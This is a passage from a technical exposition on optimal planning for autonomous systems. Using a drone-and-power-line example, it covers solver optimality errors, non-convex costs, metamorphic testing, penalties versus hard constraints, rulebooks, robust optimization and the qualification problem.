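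False claims of optimality occur in other optimization software. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, wrongly claimed optimality nine times on four problem instances. Recording the proofs that exposed these errors added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but checking them took a median of almost six times as long as solving. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), on a different type of problem, checking took about 43 times as long as solving, which the paper describes as too slow for practical use. An operator could wait for such a check before a mission, but there would probably not be time for one when a drone has to replan in the air.

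### Local minima

So far the drone has chosen among a few separate actions. The exact path of a flight is a continuous choice, and planners often make it by *numerical optimization*, which starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. Whether this finds the best path depends on the shape of the cost function. A function f is *convex* if, for any two solutions x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

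f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y).

A cost function is convex if the cost of a weighted average of two solutions is never higher than the same weighted average of their costs. The graph of such a function is shaped like a bowl. A *local minimum* is a solution that no small change improves. If the cost function is convex, a local minimum is also the best solution overall, because if a better one existed elsewhere, a small step towards it would already reduce the cost.

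An obstacle can destroy this property. Draw a map on which each unit of distance takes one unit of charge, with the base at (0, 0) and the tower at (30, 0). Halfway between them, a wall too high to fly over runs from (15, −8) to (15, 20). Consider paths that fly straight to a point (15, y) and then straight on to the tower. Their cost is

f(y) = 2√(15² + y²),

except for y between −8 and 20, where the path hits the wall and the cost is infinite. Passing the lower end of the wall costs f(−8) = 34, and passing the upper end costs f(20) = 50. The average of the two costs is 42, but the average of the two paths, y = 6, goes through the wall. The function is therefore not convex.

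Suppose the optimizer starts at y = 36, where the path has length 78. Each small reduction in y shortens the path until y = 20, where its length is 50. The optimizer stops there because a larger y would lengthen the path and a slightly smaller one would make it hit the wall. It therefore misses the path of length 34, which it would have found if it had started at y = −20.

The mistake wastes energy, and here it also affects validity. Two flights of 34 units and a photograph use 78, so the drone lands with 22 and the plan is valid. Two flights of 50 and a photograph would use 110, more than a full battery holds. A planner that relied on this optimizer would wrongly report that no valid plan exists.

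Starting from several different guesses makes such mistakes less likely but does not prove that a plan is optimal. The straight-line distance, 30, is a lower bound, but it is too low to prove that 34 is optimal. Treating the two sides of the wall separately gives a proof. The cost function is convex on each side, so the minimum is 50 on one side and 34 on the other. Every path has to pass one end of the wall or the other, so no path can cost less than 34, and the path that costs 34 is optimal. Each additional obstacle can double the number of cases, so twenty obstacles may give about a million.

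A limit on computing time has a similar effect. Schumann and He (2020), in *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, a report for NASA on software assurance, point out that numerical optimizers typically repeat a loop until the error is small enough, and that nobody can tell in advance how long this will take. Safety-critical software usually needs a known maximum running time. An optimizer that runs 80 times a second has 12.5 milliseconds for each run and must return its best result so far when that time is up. If the drone's optimizer reduces y by 2 in each round and has time for five rounds, it lowers y from 36 to 26 and returns a path with a cost of about 60. More time would bring the cost down to 50, but no further, and in neither case would the optimizer indicate that a lower-cost path exists.

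If A* runs out of time, the smallest f on its list is still a lower bound on the cost of any plan, provided the heuristic is admissible. For example, if the planner already has the 75-unit plan from another method and the smallest f is 70, it can report that its plan costs at most 5 units more than an optimal one.

### Testing without a known answer

Testing whether a planner is optimal ordinarily requires knowing the optimal cost. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this by comparing the planner's answers to two related problems. The tester changes a problem in a way whose effect on the optimal cost is known, at least in direction, and checks whether the costs of the planner's plans change accordingly.

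For example, requiring the drone to pass through an additional point can never make the shortest path shorter. Suppose the planner has returned the 50-unit path around the wall. The tester adds the point (15, −8), and the planner now returns a path of 34 units. The tester can conclude that the first path was not optimal without knowing the shortest path. An additional point above the wall would not have exposed the error. The test would also miss a planner whose paths were all exactly twice as long as necessary, because doubling every length does not change which path is longer.

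Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, applied the method to agents that carry out instructions in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household environments. They used four changes, none of which should lead to a cheaper solution:

- sending the agent towards some other position first;
- replacing one of its actions with an irrelevant one, and letting it plan again from there;
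- making the goal stricter, for instance by asking it to pick up a pillow instead of just finding it;
- changing something irrelevant, such as the lighting or the material of the furniture.

In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the testers added an intermediate goal. Across four planning models, the method detected violations at an average rate of 31.9%, with individual rates between 18.7% and 67.2%. A filter that favoured tests likely to expose different kinds of violation improved the rate by 4.3%. It is less clear how much better the method is than its competitors, because the abstract reports a 16.8% relative improvement over the best of six, while the introduction mentions four, with a detection rate of only 5.7%.

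With the first three changes, a violation proves that the original plan was not optimal, because the better solution to the changed problem also solves the original one. With the fourth, this is true only if the change really is irrelevant. These agents choose whichever action seems most likely to complete the instruction, and nobody had guaranteed that their plans were optimal, so the results only measure how wasteful the agents are.

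Researchers have also used metamorphic testing on software that is meant to optimize. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI planners in *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning*, and *Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (2024) describes testing the program that Panasonic uses to assign orders to delivery robots in a Japanese town. For learned policies, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* compares how a policy performs from two states, one of which is easier to solve than the other. If the policy does worse from the easier state, its behaviour there is not optimal.

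### Optimal for the wrong cost function

A proof of optimality holds only for the given domain model and cost function. Pereira and colleagues warn that if the PDDL model is inaccurate, an optimal plan may still be unsafe or suboptimal for the real system. For example, if rising wind increases the cost of one route during the flight, a different plan may become optimal. *RPX* (2026) has the same limit. It certifies that one numerical optimization model is a correct reformulation of another, but separate validation is needed to check that the models faithfully translate the original request from ordinary language.

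Suppose a playground lies at the lower end of the wall. The operator would rather postpone the flight than send a drone over children, but the cost function counts only energy. The 34-unit path is valid and optimal, and a certificate would confirm it. Better optimization makes the result worse in this case, because an optimizer stuck at the upper end of the wall would have avoided the playground by accident, while one that reliably finds the minimum will send the drone over it unless someone penalizes or forbids that route.

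## Safety constraints and the shape of the cost function

Penalizing a route and forbidding it can lead to different plans, even if both address the same concern. Suppose a power line runs beside the direct route to the tower, and the operator sets a minimum distance from the line. The direct route passes 8 m closer than this minimum on each leg. A longer route stays far enough away but uses 34 units of charge per leg instead of 30. As before, wind multiplies the energy of each leg by k, the photograph uses 10 units, and the drone must land with at least 20.

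### Four ways to write the rule

If the rule is a hard constraint, the planner may not use the short route. Any plan it returns keeps the distance, at least in the model. But the long route uses 68k + 10 units, which preserves the reserve only while k ≤ 70/68, or about 1.03. In stronger wind there is no valid plan, so someone must decide beforehand what the drone does in that case.

If the rule is a *penalty*, the planner may break it but pays w for every metre by which a leg is too close. The short route is 8 m too close on both legs, so the two plans cost

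- short route: 60k + 10 + 16w
- long route: 68k + 10

and the planner takes the long route when w is greater than k/2. A penalty does not guarantee that the drone keeps its distance. It guarantees an exchange rate: the planner accepts a metre of violation only if this saves at least w units.

A *strict priority order*, also called a lexicographic order, ranks plans by distance first, and by energy only if they are equal on distance. No energy saving can then justify flying closer to the line. The drone may still break the rule, because if every plan the battery allows breaks it, the planner picks the one that breaks it least.

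The remaining option is to limit an average. In a *Markov decision process*, each action can lead to several next states with given probabilities, and the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds upper bounds on other expected quantities. Pinto describes a vehicle that plans this way. An attempt to drive into the next region may succeed, end in a different region or fail, and the model records the fuel, time and exposure to threats for each outcome. The mission planner passes these figures to the motion planner as upper bounds and checks after each action whether the vehicle stayed within them.

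Suppose the operator limits the drone's violation to an average of 4 m per flight, summed over both legs. The short route adds up to 16 m of violation, so in calm air the policy with the lowest expected energy takes it on one flight in four, chosen at random. Average consumption falls from 78 units to 76, but about one flight in four still passes 8 m too close on each leg. Because a bound on an average guarantees nothing about a single flight, it is more useful to bound a quantity that is 1 for a flight that breaks the rule and 0 for any other. Its expected value is the probability of breaking the rule, which an operator can limit to 1%, for example, when gusts make it impossible to rule out a violation. The guarantee depends on the probabilities in the model being right.

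The four versions give different results as the wind rises. The battery reserve remains a hard constraint in all of them.

| Distance rule | k = 1 | k = 1.025 | k = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | long route | long route | no valid plan |
| Penalty with w = 0.51 | long route | short route | short route |
| Strict order, distance before energy | long route | long route | short route |
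| At most 4 m per flight on average | short route on one flight in four | short route on one flight in four | no valid policy |

The right result at k = 1.05 depends on the situation. Before take-off, the operator can postpone the flight, so reporting failure does no harm. If the drone is already in the air, a plan that breaks the rule slightly may be better than no plan.

### When a penalty gives the same plan as a constraint

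A penalty is *exact* if it leads to the same optimal plan as the hard constraint. With only two routes, any weight above 0.515 is exact whenever the wind is weak enough for some plan to satisfy the constraint. In stronger wind, no weight is exact, because no plan satisfies the constraint, but a planner using the penalty still sends the drone past the power line.

A real drone can also fly anywhere between the two routes. Let v be the number of metres by which a leg is too close, and suppose that in calm air the leg takes

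30 + (8 − v)²/16

units. This gives 30 units at v = 8 and 34 at v = 0, as before. With a penalty of w per metre, the total is lowest at v = 8(1 − w) if w is below 1, and at v = 0 otherwise. A weight of 0.9, more than enough for two routes, now leaves the drone 0.8 m too close. Cutting the full 8 m saves half a unit per metre on average, but the first metre saves almost a whole unit. The weight has to be at least as large as the saving per metre right at the edge of the rule, which mathematicians call the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*.

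Many planners square the violation instead, because a smooth function is easier to minimize. With a penalty of wv², the lowest total is at

v = 1/(2w + 1/8),

which is about 47 cm for w = 1, 5 cm for w = 10 and 5 mm for w = 100, but never zero. The charge for a very small violation is always less than the energy it saves, because squaring makes a small number much smaller.

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both results for several ranked rules. Penalties proportional to the violation can be exact at finite weights. Squared penalties are never exact at finite weights if the rule constrains the optimum (its multiplier is not zero), and the remaining violation shrinks in proportion to 1/w, where w is the weight.

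For the penalty to be exact, some plan must satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier must be finite. The standard results also assume that the problem is convex. Without convexity, a weight that is high enough near the best permitted plan may be too low elsewhere. Suppose flying 1 m too close saved only 0.1 units, but a shortcut 8 m too close saved 4. A weight of 0.2 per metre would keep the drone from drifting slightly towards the line, but the planner would still take the shortcut because it would add only 1.6 in penalties. The optimizer must also find the global minimum, not just a local one.

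The required weight also depends on the conditions. In wind, the saving per metre grows with k, so the weight has to be at least k. A weight of 1 is exact in calm air but not in a slight headwind.

Hajieghrary and colleagues measured how long exact weights stay valid in a driving simulator. Their planner uses model predictive control, so it plans three seconds ahead, carries out the first tenth of a second and plans again. It has three ranked groups of rules, for safety, law and comfort. For 14 types of traffic situation, they calculated which weights would reproduce the strict order at moments 2.5 seconds apart. In each of the 14, no single set of weights worked at every sampled moment. Weights calculated for one moment were also correct for another in 85 of 219 comparisons (39%).

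They then examined one episode, following a slow car, at every tenth of a second. Exact weights existed at 83 of the 144 moments, but they were usually no longer exact a tenth of a second later, and none stayed exact for longer than 0.3 seconds. The set of rules that limited the car changed at almost every step, which changed the weights needed. The weights may be steadier in other kinds of driving, since this finer measurement covers only one episode. Still, it seems unlikely that weights chosen once, at design time, could be relied on to act as constraints throughout a journey.

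### Small changes that switch the plan

With only the two routes available and w = 0.51, the planner takes the long route in calm air, although its cost is only 0.16 units lower. Once k exceeds 1.02, the planner switches to the short route, and the drone flies 8 m closer to the line on both legs. The switch isn't forced, because the battery would allow the long route up to about k = 1.03. It is also hard to see in the lowest cost. Both plans have a cost of 79.36 at k = 1.02, so a graph of the lowest cost against the wind bends only slightly there.

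A small change in the weight can do the same. If a programmer rounds 0.51 to 0.5, the two routes have the same cost in calm air, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines how close the drone flies to the power line.

Some optimal plans change gradually instead of jumping. If the drone can fly anywhere between the two routes and the energy follows the formula above, the best path for w = 0.51 moves only 8 cm when k rises from 1 to 1.02. Jumps occur when the planner chooses among separate alternatives, such as two routes, two sides of a wall, or flying now and flying later. Most missions involve some such choices.

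This makes it risky to generalize from tests. A thousand simulated flights in calm air would all take the long route, but they would not show whether the drone keeps its distance at k = 1.025.

In *Vector Cost Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems with Contemporary Validation Strategies*, Toaz, Goss and colleagues (2025) tested a more complicated planner in simulated races where one car tried to overtake another on a circular track. The planner added up weighted costs for lack of progress, distance from the centre of the track and closeness to the other car. They tried 125 combinations of weights from each of four starting positions, and none of the 500 races ended in a collision. They then used a search program that looks for the boundary between success and failure and follows it. This search did find collisions, and they estimated that 6% to 9% of the possible weight settings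 would cause one, depending on the starting position. Near the boundary, a slight change in the weights could turn a safe pass into a crash.

The percentages may be too high, since a grid of 125 settings would normally hit a region of that size several times. But the crashes show a real failure that had not appeared in 500 clean races. For the drone, we can calculate the boundary, k = 2w, and test on both sides of it. For planners with no such formula, searching for the boundary is probably a better use of simulation time than repeating ordinary conditions.

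### Optimal plans lie on the edge

A hard constraint stops the planner from trading violations of the minimum distance for lower energy use, but it can leave the plan with no margin for error. The drone uses less energy the closer it flies to the power line, so the optimal path runs exactly at the minimum distance. If the map places the line 10 cm too far away, the drone flies 10 cm too close. The same happens whenever a constraint stops the cost from falling further. An exact penalty gives the same plan, so it has the same problem.

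A *linear program* minimizes a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The permitted solutions form a shape with flat sides, and standard methods return an optimal solution at one of its corners, which lies exactly at several of the limits.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured how badly the optimal solutions to 90 linear programs could break their constraints after small changes to the data. The programs came from NETLIB, a public collection for testing solvers. The researchers changed only coefficients that were clearly uncertain. For example, one constraint in a problem called PILOT4 contains the coefficient 8.598819. Lecture slides from Stanford CME 307, an optimization course, point out that such numbers are estimates, so they are unlikely to be known to seven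 digits.

That constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.387405. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski drew 1,000 random sets of changes of up to 0.1% and checked the original solution against each. The solution violated the constraint half the time. In 18% of cases the sum fell short by more than 150% of the required value, and the average violation was 125%, or about 29. Changes of at most 0.1% can shift the sum by 29 only if the absolute values of its terms add up to at least 29,000, so the sum must consist of large terms that nearly cancel.

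*Robust linear Optimization*, part of the documentation for the commercial solver MOSEK, summarizes the results for the whole collection, given there as 94 problems. In 13 of them, changes of 0.01% could make the optimal solution break some constraint by 50% or more, with a probability too high to ignore. The solver had made no mistake in these 13, and a certificate of optimality would have confirmed each solution. It would also be hard to tell from the optimal cost alone which problems were fragile.

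### Planning for a range of data

*Robust optimization* requires a solution to satisfy the constraints for every value the uncertain data may take within a stated range. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call the resulting problem the *robust counterpart* of the original in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*.

Suppose a constraint requires a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ b, and each coefficient aᵢ may differ from its listed value by a fraction ε. In the worst case, every error reduces the sum. The robust version is therefore

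a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − ε(|a₁x₁| + … + |aₙxₙ|) ≥ b,

where the aᵢ are now the listed values. The subtracted term is a safety margin that depends on the solution. Solutions made of large terms that cancel need a large margin, so the optimizer avoids them unless they are worth it. The problem can still be written as a linear program.

Assuming that every coefficient is wrong in the worst direction at once may be too pessimistic. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also allow the errors to range over an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which excludes the corners where all errors are at their largest. The robust counterpart is then nonlinear but still convex, and solvers can handle it efficiently.

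For the NETLIB problems, the robust solutions were almost as good as the original optima, which surprised Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. One plausible explanation is that these problems had many solutions of nearly equal cost, and the solver had returned a fragile one. In other problems, protection can lead to a larger loss. In a small example from MOSEK, adjusting the optimal solution to the true data reduces the expected profit by 11%, from 8,820 to 7,843.

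Robustness is hard to achieve for the drone too, because it has little charge to spare. If the map may be wrong by 0.5 m, the drone has to fly 0.5 m farther from the line. By the formula above, with v = −0.5, this takes about one extra unit per flight. That is only 1.3% more energy, but it lowers the strongest wind in which the plan is valid from k = 1.029 to 1.014. If the map may be wrong by 1 m, the drone would land with 19.9 units even in calm air, so no valid plan remains. Protection against one error can use up the margin that protected against another. The guarantee also covers only the stated range, so a plan made for a map error of 0.5 m is not valid if the error is 0.6 m.

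### Rulebooks

Road vehicles face many rules that can conflict, and a car in traffic usually cannot respond to a conflict by reporting that no valid plan exists. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) therefore use no hard constraints and only rank possible outcomes from better to worse.

A *rule* is a function that assigns each outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be 1 whenever the car exceeds the limit, but then if the car had to speed briefly, slowing down again would not lower the number. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car exceeds the limit, or to multiply this time by the excess speed. Similarly, the number for a rule against hitting people can be the kinetic energy transferred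 to them, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between some of them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If every rule has a higher or lower priority than every other rule, this gives the strict priority order described earlier.

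The priorities among rules may leave some pairs unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes three possible relations between two rules. One may outrank the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. They may have equal rank, in which case a planner can combine them in a weighted sum. Or they may be incomparable, as with protecting property and protecting animals.

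When two rules are incomparable, the plans that break them can be incomparable too. Suppose the drone's rulebook treats the battery reserve as a rule like any other and does not rank it against the distance from the power line. At k = 1.05, the long route lands the drone 1.4 units below its reserve, while the short route passes 8 m too close on each leg. The rulebook ranks neither plan above the other, so either is acceptable. This may be deliberate, or nobody may have considered the conflict. The planner will choose one of them anyway, so developers have to decide which plan they prefer or accept whichever one the software picks.

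Censi and colleagues define three ways to extend a rulebook without reversing any existing strict preference between outcomes. Developers may add a priority between unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others. This is useful for verification because a preference established for an international rulebook still holds in every national version built from it in these ways. Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier preferences.

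The right order of priority may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may matter more than staying on the correct side of the road. Someone then has to specify when each order applies, and a car that misjudges the situation will apply the wrong one.

### The case for and against weighted sums

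A weighted sum cannot select some sensible plans, whatever its weights. Suppose the drone has a third route, 3 m too close and using 33 units of energy per leg. In calm air, the costs per leg are 30 + 8w for the short route, 33 + 3w for the middle one and 34 for the long one. The middle route beats the long one only if w is below 1/3, and it beats the short one only if w is above 0.6. No weight satisfies both conditions, although neither of the other routes is better on both distance and energy. A hard constraint that the drone be at most 4 m too close would select the middle route. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) cite this limitation in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* and add that suitable weights vary greatly between situations and that people easily misinterpret them.

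Weights are also hard to justify. In *Runtime-Bounded Tunable Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Dolan and Lee mention an earlier planner whose cost function added up thirteen terms. It would be difficult to explain to a regulator why one of them has a weight of 3 and not 4. A statement that avoiding pedestrians takes priority over comfort is easier to discuss.

In the races described above, Toaz and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a *vector cost*, which keeps the objectives separate. Their planner looks for an action that no other action beats on every objective, and that is not the worst available on any single one. If it finds none, it uses the weighted sum. With this planner, the car overtook its opponent in 448 of 500 races and left the track in 50, compared with 318 and 120 for the weighted sum alone. However, the 125 combinations of weights included zeros for staying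 on the track and for keeping clear of the other car. The experiment therefore shows that the vector cost works better when the weights are badly chosen, but not whether it does so when they are chosen well.

The main argument for weighted sums is speed. To follow a strict order exactly, a planner usually optimizes the most important rule, fixes the result, optimizes the next rule, and so on. With three groups of rules and a final cost for performance, each decision takes four optimizations instead of the one needed for a weighted sum, and the planner must make a decision perhaps ten to a hundred times a second.

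A strict priority order can also give tiny differences too much weight. The planner would accept a huge detour to fly one centimetre farther from the power line, because any difference in distance outweighs any difference in energy. Measured values are almost never exactly equal, so the lower-priority rules may hardly ever matter. Gu and colleagues solve this by sorting values into buckets and treating those in the same bucket as equal. With one-metre buckets, routes that are 3.2 m and 3.7 m too close tie on distance, so the planner picks the one that uses less energy. But this creates new jumps at the bucket edges, since 3.99 m and 4.01 m fall into different buckets.

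With buckets, a single number can also reproduce a strict order. Halder and colleagues divide each violation into buckets and pack the bucket numbers into one integer, with the most important rule in the leading digits. For the drone, this integer could be 1,000 times the violation in whole metres plus the energy in whole units. In calm air, the short route gets 16,070 and the long one 78. The energy never reaches 1,000, so it can never outweigh a metre of violation. An ordinary optimizer can minimize this number in a single run. Without buckets, weights that reproduce the strict order do not always exist. Halder and colleagues note that they can be constructed only under specific assumptions, such as linearity or convexity.

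Engineers often try to get the same effect by making each weight much larger than the next. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared one such set of weights, in the ratio 100:10:1 for safety, law and comfort, with weights they had calculated. For nine of the eleven types of situation where they could calculate weights, the ratio was close to 1:1:1 or 2:1:1. In three of those nine, however, the result is the middle of the range they searched, so almost any weights would have worked. Their stronger evidence comes from two types of situation in which exactness required a comfort weight of at least 89. The usual method made the weights so unequal that the comfort weight was only 10.

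It is less clear how much this matters for driving. Whole simulated drives respected the order of the rules better with the calculated weights than with the usual ones in five types of situation, worse in four and equally well in two. The calculated weights also did better than exact step-by-step optimization in eight of the eleven types, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Following the order perfectly in each three-second plan does not guarantee the best result over a whole drive.

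Hard constraints and softer preferences can also coexist in one planner. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed constraints to limit a car's speed and acceleration and to keep it at least 10 m behind the vehicle in front. A function learned from recordings of human drivers scores how unusual each movement is. The paper calls this a soft constraint, but the planner enforces it like a hard one by requiring a score of at most 0.05. The reported violation rate of 0% for the learned constraint therefore shows that the planner stays within this limit, but not that the function captures what human drivers consider acceptable, because the same function is used both to plan the movements and to evaluate them.

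## Capabilities and the preconditions they depend on

Hard constraints, penalties and rulebooks are all ways of choosing among plans, and all assume that each action works as the domain model describes. Including an action in a plan relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail on its own: if the precondition holds, the machine can start the action, the action will finish, and it will have the stated effects.

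### How an action can fail although its precondition holds

Suppose the drone has reached the tower with 70 units of charge. The precondition for taking the photograph (being at the tower with at least 10 units) holds, but the camera has a fault, so the action cannot start. The model has no variable for the state of the camera, so the planner could not take the fault into account.

On another flight, a gust forces the drone down in a field halfway home, with 45 left of the 60 units it had when it started back. The model includes only two locations, the base and the tower, so no action has a precondition that holds in the field. The planner cannot plan the rest of the journey because its model treats a flight as one jump between two states. Some planning languages let a modeller explicitly require conditions to hold throughout an action, such as wind below a limit, but a gust can still violate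 them.

On a third flight, ice forms on the rotors and the return trip uses 45 units instead of 30. The action starts and finishes, but its effects differ from those expected. The drone lands with 15 units, 5 less than its reserve.

A model that gives probabilities for several outcomes of an action, as in Pinto's architecture, can cover some of these cases. For example, a modeller could specify that one photograph in a hundred fails, and the planner could then allow for a second attempt. But the planner can only allow for outcomes that somebody has listed, and these would probably not include a landing in a field.

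A precondition may also hold when the planner runs and fail later. In *RVPLAN*, Ferrando and Cardoso describe a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material on a grid. The rover may enter a cell only if the cell is empty and free of high radiation. Because radiation levels can change while the rover is driving, they generate monitors that check such conditions during execution. Their model is only a small illustration, but it also shows how easily a modeller can omit a condition. The precondition for inspecting a tank covers the positions of the rover and the tank and whether the inspection is still to be done, but not radiation. If radiation rises in the rover's current cell, the model still allows it to stay and inspect.

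### The qualification problem

In 1977, the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the general difficulty behind such omissions a name, the *qualification problem*. Fritz (2005) explains in *Execution Monitoring* that nobody can state, or reason with, all the preconditions for an action to have its intended effects. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and people will still think of others.

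*On Action Theory Change* (2014) distinguishes this from two related problems. The *frame problem* is how to infer what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact, for example that flying home does not delete the photograph. The *ramification problem* is how to capture all of an action's effects, including indirect ones, for example that moving the drone also moves everything on board.

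Many proposed solutions to the qualification problem address only part of it. According to *Reasoning about Action* (2011), they derive hidden preconditions from rules about which states are possible. Given a rule that a landing pad holds only one aircraft, a program can work out that landing requires a free pad, but it cannot work out that flying requires ice-free rotors if it has no rule about ice.

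In 1986, McCarthy proposed his own solution, a form of reasoning called *circumscription*, which assumes that circumstances are only as abnormal as the known facts require. The drone's software would conclude that the photograph will succeed, and withdraw this conclusion if a camera fault was detected. A planner can then work with a short list of preconditions, but the conclusion may still be wrong because the camera can have an undetected fault.

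### Whether a finite list can support a guarantee

An unconditional guarantee would mean that an action succeeds in every real situation where its listed preconditions hold. The argument against such guarantees is that, for any list, someone can describe a situation where every precondition holds and the action still fails. If the list requires a working camera, the lens may be dirty. If it also requires a clean lens, fog may block the view.

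Adding the condition "and nothing else prevents the action" to the list of preconditions makes the guarantee true, but no sensor can check that condition. A list so strict that it never holds also makes the guarantee true, but then the drone never flies. The argument therefore concerns lists that somebody can write down, that a system can check, and that hold often enough to be useful. In principle, a machine with finitely many possible states has a finite list of the states in which an action works, but nobody could write such a list for a drone and its surroundings or build the sensors to check it.

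The usual reply is that a guarantee can be conditional on named assumptions. For the drone, the guarantee could be that it returns with the photograph and at least 20 units if the wind factor k stays at or below 7/6, the battery holds the charge the gauge shows, the rotors stay free of ice and the camera works. This statement remains true in a storm, because the storm only makes one of the assumptions false.

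Naming the assumptions also makes them easier to manage. An operator can measure how often each one fails, ban flights in freezing weather or monitor the assumptions during flight. If each of the four fails on at most one flight in a thousand, then one or more of them will fail on at most four flights in a thousand, whether or not the failures are related. This figure doesn't include failures of assumptions that nobody named.

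The reply seems right, since engineers can seldom offer more than a conditional guarantee, but the difficulty then lies in the evidence for the assumptions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the support for safety claims about robots into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. A conditional guarantee typically combines them. The step from the assumptions to a valid plan can be a mathematical proof, while the claim that ice is rare rests on weather records, so calling the whole guarantee "proven" overstates the case. The paper also lists violations of hidden preconditions among the ways a robot's task can become unsafe, and notes that an early planning error may have no visible effect until a much later step.

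### Four kinds of error

Errors about preconditions and effects differ in what they do to a plan.

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The model omits that the rotors must be free of ice | The planner accepts plans that fail or do harm |
| Precondition too strict | The model requires 65 units for the flight back instead of 30 | The planner rejects plans that would work |
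| Wrong effect | The model assumes that pressing the shutter produces a photograph, but the memory card is full | Later steps rely on something that isn't true |
| Wrongly sensed condition | The gauge shows 100 units, but the battery holds 85 | The planner starts from the wrong state, and the drone lands with 15 units |

An overly strict precondition is safe only where doing nothing is safe. With the 65-unit rule, the planner finds no valid plan because the drone would have only 60 units left after the photograph, so the drone stays at base. But if the drone is already at the tower with 60 units when someone loads this model, the planner reports that the drone cannot get home, although the flight takes only 30.

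A system that repeats actions that seem to have failed can repeat one forever if the action never has the effect that the model gives it. Fritz describes a program that repeated actions this way when it executed plans on Shakey, an early mobile robot. With a full memory card, the drone would keep taking photographs at 10 units each, and the precondition would keep holding. After the third attempt, it could no longer return with its reserve intact. After the fifth, it would have 20 units left and could not return at all.

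A sensing error can make a plan fail even if the domain model is perfect. In still air, the drone's plan works even if the gauge reads up to 10 units too high, because the plan leaves 10 units to spare. A gauge that reads too low makes the planner reject plans that would work, as a strict precondition does.

It can be hard to tell from the outcome which error occurred. If the drone lands with 15 units, there may have been ice on the way back, every flight may use 37.5 units instead of 30, or the gauge may have been wrong by 15. The remedies are, respectively, to add a precondition, correct an effect and replace a sensor.

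### One plan for every behaviour of the platform

A planner's model sometimes omits a precondition that the engineers who built the hardware know about, such as that a component must cool down between uses. In *Platform-Aware Mission Planning*, Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues (2025) keep separate models of the planning problem and the hardware, and look for a plan that works in both.

The mission model contains a goal and actions with durations. The platform model is a *timed automaton*, a set of states with transitions between them and clocks that restrict when each transition may happen. Starting or ending an action sends a command to the platform. Between commands, the platform may change state on its own, and the plan cannot control when or how.

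A plan π solves the problem if it meets three conditions:

- It is valid in the mission model.
- It is *executable*: whatever the platform has done so far, it can carry out each command at the planned time.
- It is *safe*: nothing that the platform may do while following the plan leads to a state on a given list of bad states.

In symbols, with ρ standing for a possible behaviour of the platform, the requirement is

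∃π: Valid(π) and ∀ρ: Executable(π, ρ) and Safe(π, ρ).

One plan has to work in every case. Panjkovic and colleagues contrast this requirement with earlier work that checked only whether the platform had at least one suitable way to carry out a given plan.

Their example is a factory process that includes two pieces of work, each lasting 20 time units. After the first, a component is hot. It needs either 10 units of waiting or a cooling action that takes 2. If the process runs for more than 50 units, the platform may enter a bad state. The mission model contains none of these facts about heat. Three plans, each starting the process at time 0, show the difference:

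- Work from 1 to 21 and from 22 to 42. The platform cannot start the second piece of work, because the component has cooled for only 1 unit.
- Work from 1 to 21 and from 32 to 52. The component has cooled, but the process is still running after 50 units, so the plan is unsafe.
- Work from 1 to 21, cool from 22 to 24, and work from 25 to 45. With the process ending soon afterwards, this plan succeeds whatever the platform does.

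The cooling action has no effect in the mission model, so a planner that used only this model would not need to include it, and one that minimized the number of actions would leave it out.

Panjkovic and colleagues compared two algorithms. One writes the whole problem as a single logical formula, "there is a plan such that for every platform behaviour…", and passes it to a general-purpose solver. If no plan of a given length exists, the algorithm tries a longer one.

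The other alternates between a planner and a checker. The planner ignores the platform and proposes an order of events, with limits on their timing. The checker takes the first event, then the first two, and so on, and checks whether any choice of times works for every platform behaviour. If none does, the planner discards all plans that begin with those events and proposes another. Rejecting only the exact plan would achieve little, because the planner could move one action by a fraction of a second and run into the same problem. In the factory, the order "work, then work again" fails at any timing, because 20 + 10 + 20 units fill the 50 available and the events cannot coincide.

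Both algorithms were tested on versions of the factory and on a rover that has to send messages from several places without letting its radio go into standby in between. Each run was limited to four hours and 20 GB of memory. The parameter κ limits how many steps of platform behaviour the algorithms consider for each event in the plan.

| κ | Solved with a single formula | Solved with planner and checker |
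|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 63 |
| 3 | 22 | 33 |
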